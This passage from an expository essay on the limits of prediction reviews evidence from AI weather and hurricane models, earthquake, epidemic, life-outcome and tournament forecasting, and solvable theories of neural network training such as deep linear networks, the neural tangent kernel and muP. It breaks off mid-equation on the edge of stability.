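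Like AI weather models, coarse networks, which received only the slow variables at long intervals, forecast well, ran backwards with some skill and had no butterfly effect. Networks that received every variable at every time step showed something close to a butterfly effect and failed when run backwards, as expected from physics, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The coarse networks probably did better because they learned the average effect of the small motions without their fast-growing errors. Large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly in the coarse network than in the true equations.

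The evidence from Pangu-Weather, a real weather model, is less clear. The model loses most of its useful range when it takes one-hour steps, but accumulated model error could explain part of that loss. In the smaller experiment, networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest steps, so a large number of steps does not by itself create butterfly-like growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that the one-hour Pangu-Weather model produces small-scale variation that its training data barely contain, which is another reason to interpret its results cautiously.

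These results make it harder to use GraphCast as evidence against Lorenz, because a model that omits fast small-scale error growth cannot show that the atmosphere lacks it. Vonich and Hakim reply that their adjusted forecasts tracked the real atmosphere, not a simulated copy, so small motions may affect large ones only weakly. That remains possible, but the follow-up weakens the case for it. The ordinary success of AI models does not contradict Lorenz either, since useful forecasts of nine or ten days are within the traditional two-week limit.

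### Weather outside the training range

Coarse-graining may help with ordinary weather but do harm when the omitted detail matters. Record-breaking weather seems a direct test of this, because a network has no local example of it to learn from. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares several AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. It counts a record whenever conditions at a point went beyond anything in ERA5 for that point and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, many of them from the same events at neighbouring points.

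Most of the AI models beat HRES on average, but HRES predicted record-breaking weather better at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

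Several papers from October 2026 dispute this inference. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested each give a single forecast, and their training pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record high is 40°C, and tomorrow's high has an 80% chance of being 36°C and a 20% chance of being 42°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 37.2°C. If the high reaches 42°C and breaks the record, this forecast will be 4.8 degrees too low, even though it was based on the correct probabilities. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which sometimes includes the extreme.

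An AI ensemble can avoid this problem by giving 42°C in a fifth of its forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two such ensembles on land temperatures in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI ensembles. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so much of its underprediction was easy to fix. But the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

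*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found similar advantages for four AI ensembles on heat and cold, and mixed results for wind. It also found that the choice of reference data can reverse the ranking. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis are two estimates of the same weather. All four AI ensembles predicted temperature better overall than the physics-based one when judged against ERA5, but three of them, all trained on ERA5, had errors 43% to 61% larger at two days when judged against the operational analysis.

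Whether HRES or the AI models do better on extremes also depends on the scoring rule. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Zhang, who led the original study, compared single-forecast models under several rules. HRES tended to win under rules that scored only the extremes that occurred, which favour a forecaster who predicts extremes too often. AI models generally won under rules that also count false alarms. The AI models mostly erred by missing extremes, and HRES by raising false alarms. In the original study, Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and found that HRES still won when they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome.

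So the claim that AI models in general fail on records no longer holds, at least for heat. But a local record may not be far outside a global model's training data. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A more controlled test is to remove a kind of weather from the training data altogether. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet without any storms of category 3 or above. These versions could not forecast category 5 storms accurately, although their general weather forecasts were as good as before. When strong storms were removed from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, so it could transfer what it had learned between regions even though it could not extrapolate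 from weak storms to strong ones. The experiment used only one, older model, but it isolates extrapolation, which counting local records does not.

### Hurricanes

Coarse models predict a tropical cyclone's track well, but they need to be supplemented to predict its peak winds. Coarse data preserve the large-scale winds that mostly steer the storm but blur the small area near its centre where the peak winds occur.

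*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ensemble forecasts of storms in 2025. The best AI model gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, but its peak winds were too weak. Unusual tracks may also be a weakness, at least in older AI models. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse on rare, sudden turns.

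The weak winds are partly a problem of training data. Alet and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's cyclone model on 20 terabytes of global weather maps and a database of about 10 megabytes that records nearly 5,000 past storms, including their peak winds. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day track forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialised high-resolution hurricane model. Evidently the coarse maps contain more information about a storm's strength than meteorologists had assumed, and a network can learn to extract it if its training data include storms' peak winds.

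The model has since done well in live use. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30% at five days, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. Its track forecasts were also less steady. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's predicted track shifted erratically before settling, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Officials who order evacuations may reasonably accept a less accurate forecast if it is steadier.

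### What a long record can establish

These live results have an advantage over the hindsight experiments because the forecasters issued their predictions before they knew the outcome. When daily forecasts beat a sensible baseline in all seasons for many years, luck and overfitting are not plausible explanations. The record therefore shows that large-scale weather is predictable at least as far ahead as today's forecasts have skill.

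Weather forecasts are useful for nine or ten days and have improved by about a day per decade. At that rate, they would take some 40 years to reach two weeks, so the forecasting record cannot show that weather is unpredictable beyond that point. The record is compatible with both Lorenz's finite limit and a much more distant one. Evidence for a limit has to come from theory and simulation.

Even a long forecasting record contains few of the events that matter most. In the 2022 data, Van Velthoven and colleagues found only 28 cases of heat that exceeded the old record by more than twice the normal year-to-year variation, and neighbouring cases may have belonged to the same heatwave. Forecasting systems also change, so a good score for last year's version is only indirect evidence about its replacement. A system that forecasts one quantity well may forecast another poorly. Local 10 reports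 that ECMWF's AI model was very good at hurricane tracks in 2025 but worse than a simple climatological baseline at intensity.

### Weather and climate

We can be confident that London will be warmer in July 2050 than in January 2050, but nobody can forecast its weather for a particular day that July. Daily weather depends on the exact state of the atmosphere, which chaos makes unpredictable, while long-run averages depend mainly on sunlight, greenhouse gases, the oceans and other conditions that change slowly or in known ways.

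Averaging removes much of the chaotic variation in weather. Suppose daily temperatures in July typically differ from their average by 4°C, and each July contains about eight independent spells of weather. An average over 30 Julys then includes 240 spells, and chance will typically shift it by only 4/√240, or about 0.26°C. A one-degree change in that average would be easy to detect, even though each day remained as hard to predict as before.

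Climate projections have a much shorter record than weather forecasts. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. Fourteen were consistent after the study corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate. That correction is fair for testing the physics, but predicting the actual temperature also required forecasting emissions, which depend on people. The projections also overlap in time and cover the same planet, so they are far from 17 independent tests.

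Averages are not always easy to predict either. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. Much of this range is due to clouds, which are too small for most climate models to simulate directly. Small changes in clouds affect how much sunlight the Earth reflects. Rainfall in a particular region is harder to project than global temperature, and an abrupt change in ocean currents could make past averages unreliable for predicting future ones.

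An AI model that forecasts weather well may not project climate well. GraphCast becomes unstable when it runs for more than about 45 days. Other networks can reproduce the main climate statistics of the simulations they were trained on. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to simplified data-driven models that respond wrongly to a change in outside conditions because their data omit some variables. In the 40 years of weather data used to train most AI models, carbon dioxide also never reached twice its pre-industrial level.

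## The forecasting record for earthquakes, epidemics and human lives

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere and measure its state every day. Seismologists know much of the physics of earthquakes but can't measure the stress along a fault ten kilometres underground. Epidemiologists can count infections, with some delay, but have no equations for how people will behave next month. Researchers who try to forecast individual lives have no such equations either and often lack the most useful data.

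### Earthquakes

Parkfield, a village in California, lies on a stretch of the San Andreas fault that produced earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993. Seismologists installed many instruments in the area, but the earthquake did not come until September 2004, and the instruments picked up no clear warning.

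Seismologists call a statement like this a prediction, because it specifies the place, time and size of one earthquake. A forecast gives only probabilities. The review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) treats forecasting as the scientifically sounder approach. Nobody has reliably predicted single large earthquakes, but their statistics are remarkably regular. If N is the number of earthquakes per year in a region with magnitude M or more, then:

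log₁₀ N = a − bM

This is the Gutenberg–Richter law. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b is close to 1 almost everywhere, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A region with 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more will have about ten of magnitude 5 or more and about one of magnitude 6 or more. Aftershocks follow Omori's law, in which their rate is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the main shock, so there are about a tenth as many per day after ten days as on the first day.

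The standard forecasting model, ETAS (short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence), treats every earthquake as a possible trigger of others. It gives the expected rate at time t as:

rate(t) = μ + Σ K·10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

Here μ is a steady background rate, and the sum runs over all past earthquakes. An earthquake of magnitude Mᵢ at time tᵢ adds a term that is larger for stronger earthquakes and fades over time according to Omori's law. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the record, and researchers fit the other constants to past data.

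Such a model can forecast the number of aftershocks in the coming week fairly well, but the chance of a larger earthquake usually stays small. If a magnitude 7 earthquake strikes a region once a century on average, the chance of one on an ordinary day is about 1 in 36,500. A smaller earthquake nearby might raise that chance a hundredfold, but only to about 1 in 365.

Patterns are easy to find in past earthquakes, so the most convincing tests are prospective, meaning that researchers fix their forecasts before the earthquakes happen. In a pseudo-prospective test, they instead hide part of the existing record from the model. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) treats such tests as preparation for prospective ones, or as a stopgap where prospective tests are not yet feasible.

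The first competitive prospective test of earthquake forecasts covered California and its surroundings from 2006 to 2010. Research groups estimated the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 4.95 or more in each of 7,682 cells about ten kilometres wide. Thirty-one such earthquakes followed, in 22 of the cells. The most successful model was based on the assumption that larger earthquakes would occur where small ones had been common. It showed real skill in forecasting where earthquakes would happen over the five years, but not when. Sixteen of the earthquakes were probably linked to one magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico, so even the five-year total depended heavily on a single event.

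More data and newer models have improved earthquake forecasts little. Better detection methods have increased the number of known small earthquakes in southern California about tenfold. But when Stockman, Lawson and Werner tested neural networks on Californian records in 2024, none of the networks beat the ETAS model, which dates from 1988.

### Epidemics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory launched in April 2020. The hub archived every forecast before anyone knew the outcome. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks and compared them with the usual baseline, which carries the latest count forward.

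The hub's ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts, did best overall. Its error was 39% lower than the baseline's, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It seldom made the best forecast for a given place and week, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Nine of the 26 other models did no better than the baseline.

Errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead, with errors 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The baseline's average error nearly doubled between one week and four, a faster increase than for most models. Eleven models beat the baseline at one week and 19 did at four, so the models' skill relative to the baseline tended to rise even as their accuracy fell.

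Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Turning points are hard to predict because small differences in R, the number of people each infected person infects, compound quickly. If each round of infection takes about five days, four weeks contain 5.6 rounds, so new infections will grow 2.8-fold if R is 1.2 and fall by 45% if R is 0.9. Near a peak, R passes through 1, and a modest change in people's caution can determine whether the epidemic grows or shrinks.

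Reported cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts and found that only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges meant to contain the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time. Teams forecast increases most often at the peak, when cases were about to stop rising. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the true number fell outside the 95% range in most places, even for forecasts one week ahead.

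COVID-19 deaths are easier to forecast than cases because most people who die of the disease have tested positive some time before, so case counts give an early signal of deaths, whereas cases have no equally clear early signal. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found a similar difference, with several models beating a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead for deaths but only over shorter periods for cases. Influenza forecasts also get worse at longer lead times and at turning points. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in 2022–23 the US ensemble's 95% prediction intervals contained the true number of hospital admissions 86% of the time one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead.

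AI has brought a moderate improvement. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that a model for COVID-19 hospital admissions, written by Google's AI system, averaged an error score of 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble. However, this test was retrospective, and health departments often correct their counts later. A model trained on corrected counts has an advantage over teams that worked in real time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) is about this problem.

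### Human lives

In 2017 sociologists organised a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how well anyone could predict the course of a child's life. The data came from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the child's birth around 2000. The 160 teams used information collected up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had experienced material hardship or eviction, and whether a parent had been laid off or had received job training.

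*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the best R² scores as 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. An R² of 0.19 means that the typical error is only 10% smaller than when predicting the average for everyone, because √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9. The best models only modestly outperformed a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression with one variable was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes mostly change slowly or in a familiar pattern, such as the parents' marriage (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Even height did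 not need a complex model, since a regression that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine also scored 0.62.

In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues published interviews with 40 of the families, together with a mathematical account of why the predictions had failed. If x is everything the data contain about a family and Y is its outcome, the expected squared error has two parts:

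Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − prediction)²

The first part is the variation in outcomes among families with identical data, which no algorithm can remove. It includes the effects of causes that the survey did not measure, events after age nine, and pure chance, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. The second part is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome of families with the same data. Data on more families or a better algorithm can shrink this gap.

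A Dutch competition came closer to separating them. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, describe how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Others used government registers for the whole population aged 18 to 45, nearly 6 million people. The organisers scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted parents who had a child) and recall R (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

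F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76.

| Method | F1 with survey | F1 with registers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model of age, sex, education, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intention to have a child, alone | 0.64 | Not recorded |
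| Language model trained further on life histories | Not tested | 0.57 |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Lack of data was not the main obstacle. The register model improved little when trained on more than 100,000 people, and a version trained on a sample the size of the survey still scored 0.50. More advanced algorithms did not help either. One team adapted life2vec, a network that other researchers had first trained on records of six million Danes (*LifeSentence*, 2026). It scored 0.57, the same as the language model and slightly less than a conventional method that combines many decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

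Missing information mattered more. The survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have a child, and their answers alone predicted births better than the registers did. The F1 scores are not strictly comparable, because 22% of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% of the register sample. But the register model had larger errors than the survey model when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the cases where both were available, so the two kinds of data were partly complementary.

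To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions, and random variation in the month of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. With perfect information about age, partnership and intentions, a model had an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 for a sample like the survey's, depending on how many births resulted from contraceptive failure. The true ceiling could be higher, because better medical data might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance, or lower, because the simulation leaves out luck in finding a partner, keeping a job or staying healthy. The best survey model scored clearly below the simulated ceiling, so chance in conception and pregnancy can't account for all of its error.

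### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of events, such as elections, prices and disease outbreaks. Their best human entrants are known as superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Because both groups were predicting the same events, this fivefold difference suggests that the ordinary forecasters were far from any intrinsic limit on how far ahead those events could be predicted.

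AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters led on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best AI model (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems statistically level with them.

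Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. A competition run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by using new human forecasts each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed Metaculus's professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans and machines.

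It is less clear that AI has let anyone forecast further ahead. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the AI systems can see the current price. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, so it is weak evidence about forecasts over several years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also reports that AI systems did significantly worse about a year earlier on questions about what would happen if some condition were met, and that experts still thought them weaker than superforecasters. The clearest gains so far are in speed and cost. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

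### Forecasts that change the outcome

People may act on a forecast about themselves and so change the outcome, whereas a weather forecast doesn't alter the weather. Cramer and colleagues list this feedback among the difficulties of predicting an epidemic. Suppose a city would have 1,000 hospital admissions if nobody published a forecast, and that a published forecast makes people cautious enough to prevent half the number of admissions it predicts. A forecast of 1,000 would lead to only 500 admissions, half the number predicted. A forecast of 667 would come true, because it would prevent about 333.

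If publishing a forecast f leads to an outcome g(f), the forecast is accurate only when f = g(f). Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists under fairly broad conditions, mainly that the outcome stays within limits and varies continuously with the forecast. A public forecast can therefore be accurate in principle even when people react to it. But forecasters have to know how people will react, and they may have little evidence about that in a new epidemic.

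David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) measured an example in financial markets. They studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns. Compared with returns in the original data, returns from trading on these characteristics were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first decline may have occurred because the patterns were partly accidental. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further decline to investors trading on the published research, which moved prices and removed some of the opportunity. AI forecasts may have a similar effect. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic suggests that they probably already influence markets slightly, because some customers use them for trading.

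### Chance and missing information

Aftershock rates and next week's deaths in an epidemic are fairly predictable, but the next large earthquake and the epidemic's next turn are not. Xu and colleagues attribute this kind of pattern to interactions that sometimes amplify a disturbance and sometimes damp it. The sizes of the responses then follow a regular distribution, but nobody can predict the size of the next one.

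Averaging helped a little in the survey of American families, where the median R² was 0.06 for scales that combine several answers and 0.02 for other outcomes. But averaging helps much less when the same cause affects everyone at once. A new virus variant, for example, raises the risk for a whole country. The national ensemble missed both the steep fall in US cases in January 2021 and the surge that December.

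A poor forecasting record can't show whether single events are inherently unpredictable or forecasters merely lack the right data. The most direct test is to add information and see whether the forecasts improve. Case counts help to forecast deaths, and people's stated intentions help to forecast births, so some of what had looked like chance was due to missing information. Seismologists can't yet add measurements of the stress deep inside a fault, so the failure at Parkfield could mean either that there was a warning sign nobody can measure or that there was no sign at all. Whether a small rupture stops or grows into a large earthquake may depend on details of the rock too fine for any instrument to detect. In that case, it would make little practical difference which explanation is right.

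The Hindustan Times article suggests that as AI forecasters improve, they may reveal how much of the future is unknowable. If they all stopped improving at about the same accuracy, that would be some evidence of a limit to prediction. But they use much of the same news and data, so they could all be missing the same facts.

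## Solvable models of neural networks and how far their results carry

Neural network researchers have the exact rules of their system and complete data on it, unlike seismologists and sociologists. But nobody can solve the equations of training on paper for a network of practical size. Theorists therefore simplify the network until they can solve its equations, then test whether the results hold for ordinary networks. Some results hold only roughly or fail, but a few are accurate enough for engineers to use on very large models.

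### Deep linear networks

Removing the nonlinear function from every neuron leaves a deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix (a table of weights):

output = W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁ × input

The weight matrices of a deep linear network multiply out to a single matrix, so the network can compute only what one linear layer can. For example, it can't compute whether exactly one of two switches is on. But it learns differently from a single layer, because the weights in different layers multiply one another.

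Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics of such networks. They split the training data into separate patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. A pattern's strength, s, depends on how much of the data it accounts for. In data about living things, the difference between animals and plants is a strong pattern because it affects many features, while the difference between robins and canaries is a weak one.

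Suppose a weight a carries a pattern into the hidden layer and a weight b carries it on to the output. The network has learned the pattern when the product u = ab reaches s. If a and b start out equal and the learning rate is very small, gradient descent gives:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Here τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The speed of learning is proportional to u, so if u starts near zero, it stays there for a long time, then rises steeply and levels off at s. For a single layer the equation is τ du/dt = s − u, and the network learns all patterns at the same relative speed. The table gives the time u takes to reach half of s, in units of τ, starting from one millionth in the two-layer network and from zero in the single layer.

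| Strength of the pattern | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

When the two-layer network has learned 90% of the strongest pattern, it has learned less than 0.01% of the weakest. Its loss therefore falls in steps, with long plateaus between them.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and specially chosen starting weights. To test it more widely, Saxe and colleagues made up 32 items, related by a five-level family tree, with 1,000 features each. The predicted curves were a reasonable approximation for a linear network that started from small random weights and for a network with nonlinear neurons, but they warned that the match for the nonlinear network probably depended on the problem.

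Later evidence is mostly qualitative. The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks reproduce several features of how children's concepts develop, including how broad categories gradually split into narrower ones. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones. No one can use these results to calculate when a large language model will learn a particular fact.

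The linear analysis also suggested how to choose starting weights for deep networks. If each of 100 layers shrinks a signal by 10%, less than 0.003% of it gets through, and learning becomes extremely slow. Saxe and colleagues showed that starting a linear network with random orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of any input, makes its learning time independent of its depth. With suitable scaling, the same starting weights also carried gradients through deep nonlinear networks with little distortion. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a model of how depth affects learning, and uses linear modules to analyse networks of max(0, s) neurons.

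### The linearised network

Another approach keeps the nonlinear neurons but assumes that the weights move very little during training. For a small enough change in the weights, one can replace the network by a first-order expansion, much as one replaces the sine of a small angle by the angle itself:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here x is the input, θ is the set of all weights and θ₀ is their starting values. The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. This linearised network's output can still depend on the input in a complicated way, but doubling a change in the weights doubles the resulting change in the output.

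Suppose the output for a training example x′ is too high by e. With the squared error e²/2 as the loss, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η moves the weights by −η e ∇f(x′; θ₀). Putting this into the expansion gives the change in the output for any other input x:

change in f(x) = −η e K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much correcting the network on one input changes its output on another. In the linearised network, K stays constant during training, so training becomes kernel regression, a problem statisticians already knew how to solve.

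The solution includes the expected error on new data. A formula that Simon published with a different group in 2023 treats the function to be learned as a sum of patterns. The kernel gives each pattern a weight λ, usually larger for smooth patterns than for rapidly varying ones. After training on n examples without noise, the network has learned roughly this share of each pattern:

λ / (λ + κ)

κ is chosen so that the shares add up to n. Suppose the kernel gives 10 patterns a weight of 1 each and 1,000 others a weight of 0.001 each. With n = 20 examples, κ is about 0.09, and the network learns about 92% of each strong pattern and about 1% of each weak one. Simon and colleagues report that such calculations accurately predict the average error of linearised networks, including on realistic data.

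But the same formula shows why these networks need so much data. Learning 90% of even one weak pattern in this case takes about 910 examples, because the kernel learns all 1,000 weak patterns at the same rate. An ordinary network can change its features, the properties of the input that its hidden neurons respond to, and concentrate on those that matter for the task. Theorists have proved that, for some tasks, this lets it learn from far fewer examples than kernel methods need.

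The kernel also does worse on real images. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues calculated the exact kernel of an infinitely wide image-recognition network. The kernel classified 77% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, about six percentage points less than an ordinary network of the same design. It also cannot explain how networks learn features, because its features are fixed before training.

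### Lazy and rich training

The weights barely move in some real networks too, depending on how they are initialized. Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w², and training has to raise the output by 1. If w starts at 10, it only has to reach 10.05, and the slope 2w changes by 0.5%, so the first-order expansion is almost exact. If w starts at 0.1, it has to reach about 1.005, and the slope grows tenfold.

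Theorists call training lazy if the network's internal features barely change and rich if they change substantially. Simon and colleagues show both kinds of training in the same small network, repeating an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues. A "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" network with three, using inputs of two numbers each. The runs differed only in a multiplier on the student's output.

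With the multiplier at 30, tiny changes in the weights changed the output enough to reduce the loss, so the weights hardly moved. With the multiplier at 0.1, the weights had to grow much more, and they gathered around the three directions that the teacher's neurons used. Someone who inspected the student's weights could see how the teacher worked after the second run, but would learn little after the first. So whether a network's weights are informative can depend on a number that the engineer sets before training.

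A similar choice arises in very wide networks. Suppose the output is the sum of N neurons' signals divided by √N. Changing one weight by 1 then changes the output by about 1/√N, so N weights moving together must each move by about 1/√N to change the output by 1. This movement is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and approaches zero as the network widens, so the NTK becomes exact. If the designer divides by N instead, each weight must move by about 1, however wide the network is.

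For several years, the best-known theory of infinitely wide networks therefore described lazy training. Theorists now mostly regard the rich limit as the right one for ordinary training, although further training of a trained language model may be close to lazy. The rich limit is much harder to solve. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon agreed that kernel theory does not apply very well to anything realistic. He also said that even the simplest nonlinear network is too complicated for a complete account of its training.

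### Tuning a large model on a small one

Theorists can get useful results from the rich limit without solving it. Before training a network, engineers have to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. Trying many values on a very large model is too expensive, and the best values for a small model are often wrong for a large one.

The reason is that random numbers partly cancel when added, while coordinated changes do not. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up signals from N others. Its weights start out random, and weights of about 1/√N give a sum of about 1. Training then changes the weights in a coordinated way. At each step, Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, so the sum changes by up to about Nη. Making the network 16 times wider without changing η makes each step change the neuron's input by 16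 times as much.

The remedy for these layers is to make η proportional to 1/N. If a learning rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256, this rule gives about 0.0006 at a width of 4,096. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, gives rules for scaling the learning rate and starting weights of every type of layer with width, so that each layer learns as fast as it can without making the network unstable.

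Greg Yang and colleagues tested it in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). As they widened a language model, the best learning rate fell under the usual setup but stayed nearly constant under μP. According to Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) and Hyperparameter Transfer (μTransfer)*, settings tuned on a model with 13 million weights let BERT-large, a language model with 350 million, beat its published results. The tuning took as much compute as training BERT-large once. Settings tuned on a 40-million-weight model did the same for the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, which is about 170 times larger, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training.

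This is a large extrapolation, but it concerns only a few training settings. μP gives the learning rate to use but does not predict what the model will learn or how well it will perform. Its mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why transfer works so well at practical widths. Later work has extended the method from width to depth.

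Theory has also helped explain how the learning rate should change with the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. Engineers had found that if they doubled both the batch size and the learning rate and took half as many steps, ordinary gradient descent followed nearly the same path. Theorists explained this by treating the randomness of small batches as noise in a continuous process. In 2022 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues extended the argument to Adam and similar methods. They concluded that for these methods the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so it should double when the batch size quadruples.

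### The edge of stability

Theorists have also had some success with training itself, for networks of realistic design. Gradient descent moves downhill on the loss, but a step that is too long overshoots. Near the bottom of a valley shaped like a parabola, with loss ½Sx², one step at learning rate η changes the position x to:

(1 − ηS) x

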